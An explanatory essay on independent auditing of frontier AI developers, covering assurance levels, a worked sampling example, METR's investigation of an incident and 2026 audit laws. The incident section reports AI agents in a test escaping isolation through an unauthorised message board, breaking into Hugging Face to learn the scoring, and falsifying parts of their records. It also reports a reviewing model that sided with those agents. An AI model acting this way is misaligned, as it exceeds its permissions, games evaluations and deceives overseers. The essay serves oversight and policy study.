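Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that a three-week audit and a three-year audit do not produce the same certificate. Each level shows how much the auditor checked and how much the auditor took on trust.

| Level | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months; queries to several versions of one system, with some filters switched off; a few internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says about its practices, and everything about systems outside the audit | Testing found no glaring problems in this system |
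| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; some model internals, samples of training logs, records of computing power, safety documents and interviews across departments | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company did what its policies require in the areas examined |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine any process and question any relevant employee | That the monitoring tools and hardware are sound, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The finding is very likely true, and the company has probably not hidden a major training run |
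| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records across all infrastructure, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography | The finding holds even if a well-funded company is trying to cheat |

The third column is probably the most useful to readers. An honest, competent AAL-1 report can still be wrong because the company misled the auditor. AAL-2 can catch negligence and selective reporting of favourable results, but it is unlikely to uncover sophisticated fraud.

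Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They suggest that governments might eventually need AAL-4 to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels.

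According to the paper's summary, neither of the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, was feasible at the time of writing. The detailed discussion describes AAL-3 as at least very difficult and only AAL-4 as infeasible. The main obstacle at AAL-3 is accounting for all of a company's computing power, with cryptographic evidence of what each training run did. AAL-4 also requires formally verified software and checks for tampered chips, including destroying some samples to examine them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have tried out secure hardware that protects both the company's model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small systems not in commercial use. The $1,000 attack on hardware attestation is another problem.

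Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. Those dates look optimistic, because the work needs experienced auditors as well as new technology.

### One company claim at two levels

Suppose an AI company with 12 models in internal use claims, "We test every new model for the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks before our staff may use it, and we withhold any model that fails." The following audits are invented, but their methods come from the definitions of the levels.

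At AAL-1, the company gives the auditor access to its newest model for three weeks. The auditor runs its own cyberattack tests with the safety filters on and off, reads the written testing policy and interviews the manager responsible for it. The auditor could then report that it found no evidence that this model can reliably carry out serious attacks, and that the policy requires a test before internal use. It would know almost nothing about the other 11 models or what happens when a team is in a hurry.

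At AAL-2, the auditor spends several months on the claim and chooses four of the 12 models at random. For each, it repeats some of the company's tests, compares the date of the original test with the date staff first used the model, and asks engineers what happened. It also checks that the models it received are the ones in use. If everything matches, it can report that the company followed its policy for those four models.

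An AAL-2 audit is much better at finding a repeated failure than a single one. If the company skipped the test for just one of the 12 models, a random sample of four would miss it two times in three. If it skipped the test for three, the sample would include at least one of them about 75% of the time. The audit might never find a thirteenth model that the company left off the list. To find it, the auditor would need the complete record of computing power that AAL-3 requires.

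### What outside evaluators do now

Most outside evaluators of frontier models have had no more access than an ordinary customer, according to Brundage and colleagues, who surveyed the field in December 2025. Evaluators mostly measured what a model could do at one moment and rarely examined how the company made decisions. Companies set the terms in confidential contracts, and their published reports sometimes left out the evaluator's name.

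There were exceptions. British and American government institutes tested some models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened when OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from another research group, Redwood Research, examine its records.

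#### What the internal records revealed

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models had taken part, what instructions they had received and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but returned twice and spent six days there in all. They read messages the agents had exchanged, analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

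They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* had reported OpenAI's initial account, in which the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. After reading the agents' reasoning, METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Someone trying to prevent a repeat would want to know the agents' motive, and no outsider could have established it by querying a model.

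The case also supports auditing the whole company. In the largest set of transcripts, 1,074 of 1,196 came from an internal OpenAI model, so an audit of only the company's public products could have missed the model most involved.

The investigators' check for missing evidence is worth copying. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of that set, OpenAI provided a much broader one. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. An auditor of a lender could similarly pick refusal letters at random and look for each refusal in the decision logs.

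#### What the investigation left open

The seven questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate. A reader could easily mistake a thorough answer to the agreed questions for approval of the company.

The researchers could not run the internal model, which OpenAI had deactivated. They also had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, for much of the analysis. METR acknowledges that this model made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and could have lied without the researchers noticing. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified small parts of the record.

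OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Every audit report should include such a statement, because it takes little effort to add and readers learn much more from it than from redactions alone.

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, which is within the estimated price range of an entire AAL-1 audit. It admits that, while drafting and editing, it considered whether its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. METR stands by its conclusions, but an investigator who needs an invitation has a reason to avoid offending the company, even without a fee. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run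 the models, read full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. OpenAI provided the transcripts and interviews, but the arrangement was voluntary, so METR had no right to the rest.

### The rules in December 2026

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Skadden (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the annual audits start a year later. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Cooley, 2026).

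That definition may become outdated. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, some of those models will fall below the Illinois threshold. Brundage and colleagues instead define the frontier by what models can do, because capability is more closely related to risk than computing power is.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to DLA Piper (2026). It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of frontier models. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) adds that developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The duties on internal use are a strength because they cover models that customers never see. But the developer writes its own framework,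 and if the framework is vague, an auditor checking compliance will have few grounds to fail the developer. The developer also hires the auditor, which the Gujarat trial suggests is a serious weakness.

The penalties are modest. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The $1 million maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year, and it is about the same as the lowest estimated price of an AAL-2 audit. Bad publicity and lawsuits may give companies a stronger reason to comply.

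California and Virginia have begun with the auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California laws from 2026. The group advised on the Illinois bill and testified for the California ones. Under SB 813, a state agency is to convene working groups that will set standards for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how the state could license auditors, which may lead to a bill in early 2027.

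Congress has not passed an equivalent law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, includes a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers.

| Measure | What it does | Dates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers | In force 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | How demanding each developer's framework will be |
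| California SB 813 | Starts work on standards for verification organisations | Passed in 2026 | What the standards will say |
| California AB 1405 | Restricts AI auditing to registered auditors | Passed in 2026 | Whether registered auditors do good work |
| Virginia HB 797 | Orders a study of licensing | Possible bill in early 2027 | Whether Virginia will license anyone |
| White House accord | Calls on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators | Signed 29 September 2026 | Who counts as an independent auditor |

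The White House accord, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, has the least legal force of these measures. *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement with four layers of controls, including independent audits and board oversight. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

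The outside auditors or evaluators are supposed to assess whether the companies' internal controls work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who may carry out these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit if the rules favoured accredited firms, but the criticism is still fair. New York's hiring law showed how much such definitions can matter.

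### Who should do the checking

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models and proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies to verify that the companies were slowing down. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Krywko reports that Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not to remove a finding because it was unfavourable.

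Auditors have good reason to work on a company's premises. A company can slow its public releases while continuing to train stronger models, and outsiders who test only the released ones would not know. METR's work at OpenAI also improved when its researchers could ask staff how they had assembled the data and then request more. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all, because even a million documents can be useless.

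Chiodo nevertheless thinks Amodei's proposal is naive, because auditors who work inside a company make friends there and find it harder to criticise them. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also distrust the company's right to redact. Much of this seems fixable if someone other than the company chooses and pays the evaluators, moves them to another company every year or two, and decides disputes over redactions. Without such changes, embedded evaluators would probably learn a great deal but publish less of it than they should.

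Government testing is another way to keep the assessor financially independent of the company. An executive order from June lets the federal government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees, according to an Associated Press report (Newsday, 2026). Government testers can use classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that a private firm may not have. But a government examination can be as closed to the public as a private one. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led a coalition asking the president to publish the government's confidential framework for these reviews.

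Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments could do most of the auditing, because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models. They also prefer not to concentrate power over AI in one institution. They would have private firms carry out the audits, while governments set minimum standards, supervise the auditors and punish negligence. This division seems sensible for routine audits, but governments will probably have to do more of the testing themselves when it involves weapons.

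In a warning that applies to all these designs, the Center for Democracy and Technology says that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Brundage and colleagues count it as a benefit that a company could use an audit in court as evidence of reasonable care, but this could also lead to the last of those outcomes. A company deserves that protection if the audit was thorough. But after an AAL-1 audit of one model, it might use a few weeks of testing to defend itself against people harmed by something the auditor never examined.

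The current laws are open to the same criticism because they focus on catastrophic risks. Brundage and colleagues find that California's and New York's earlier frontier laws do not cover harms such as emotional dependence on AI, and DLA Piper describes the Illinois law as very similar apart from its audits. A developer could therefore pass its Illinois audit even if its model helps a lender reject creditworthy borrowers because of their postcodes. Legislators could reduce this risk by requiring every published audit to state its assurance level and list what it did not cover, and by denying companies any legal protection for matters outside the audit's scope.
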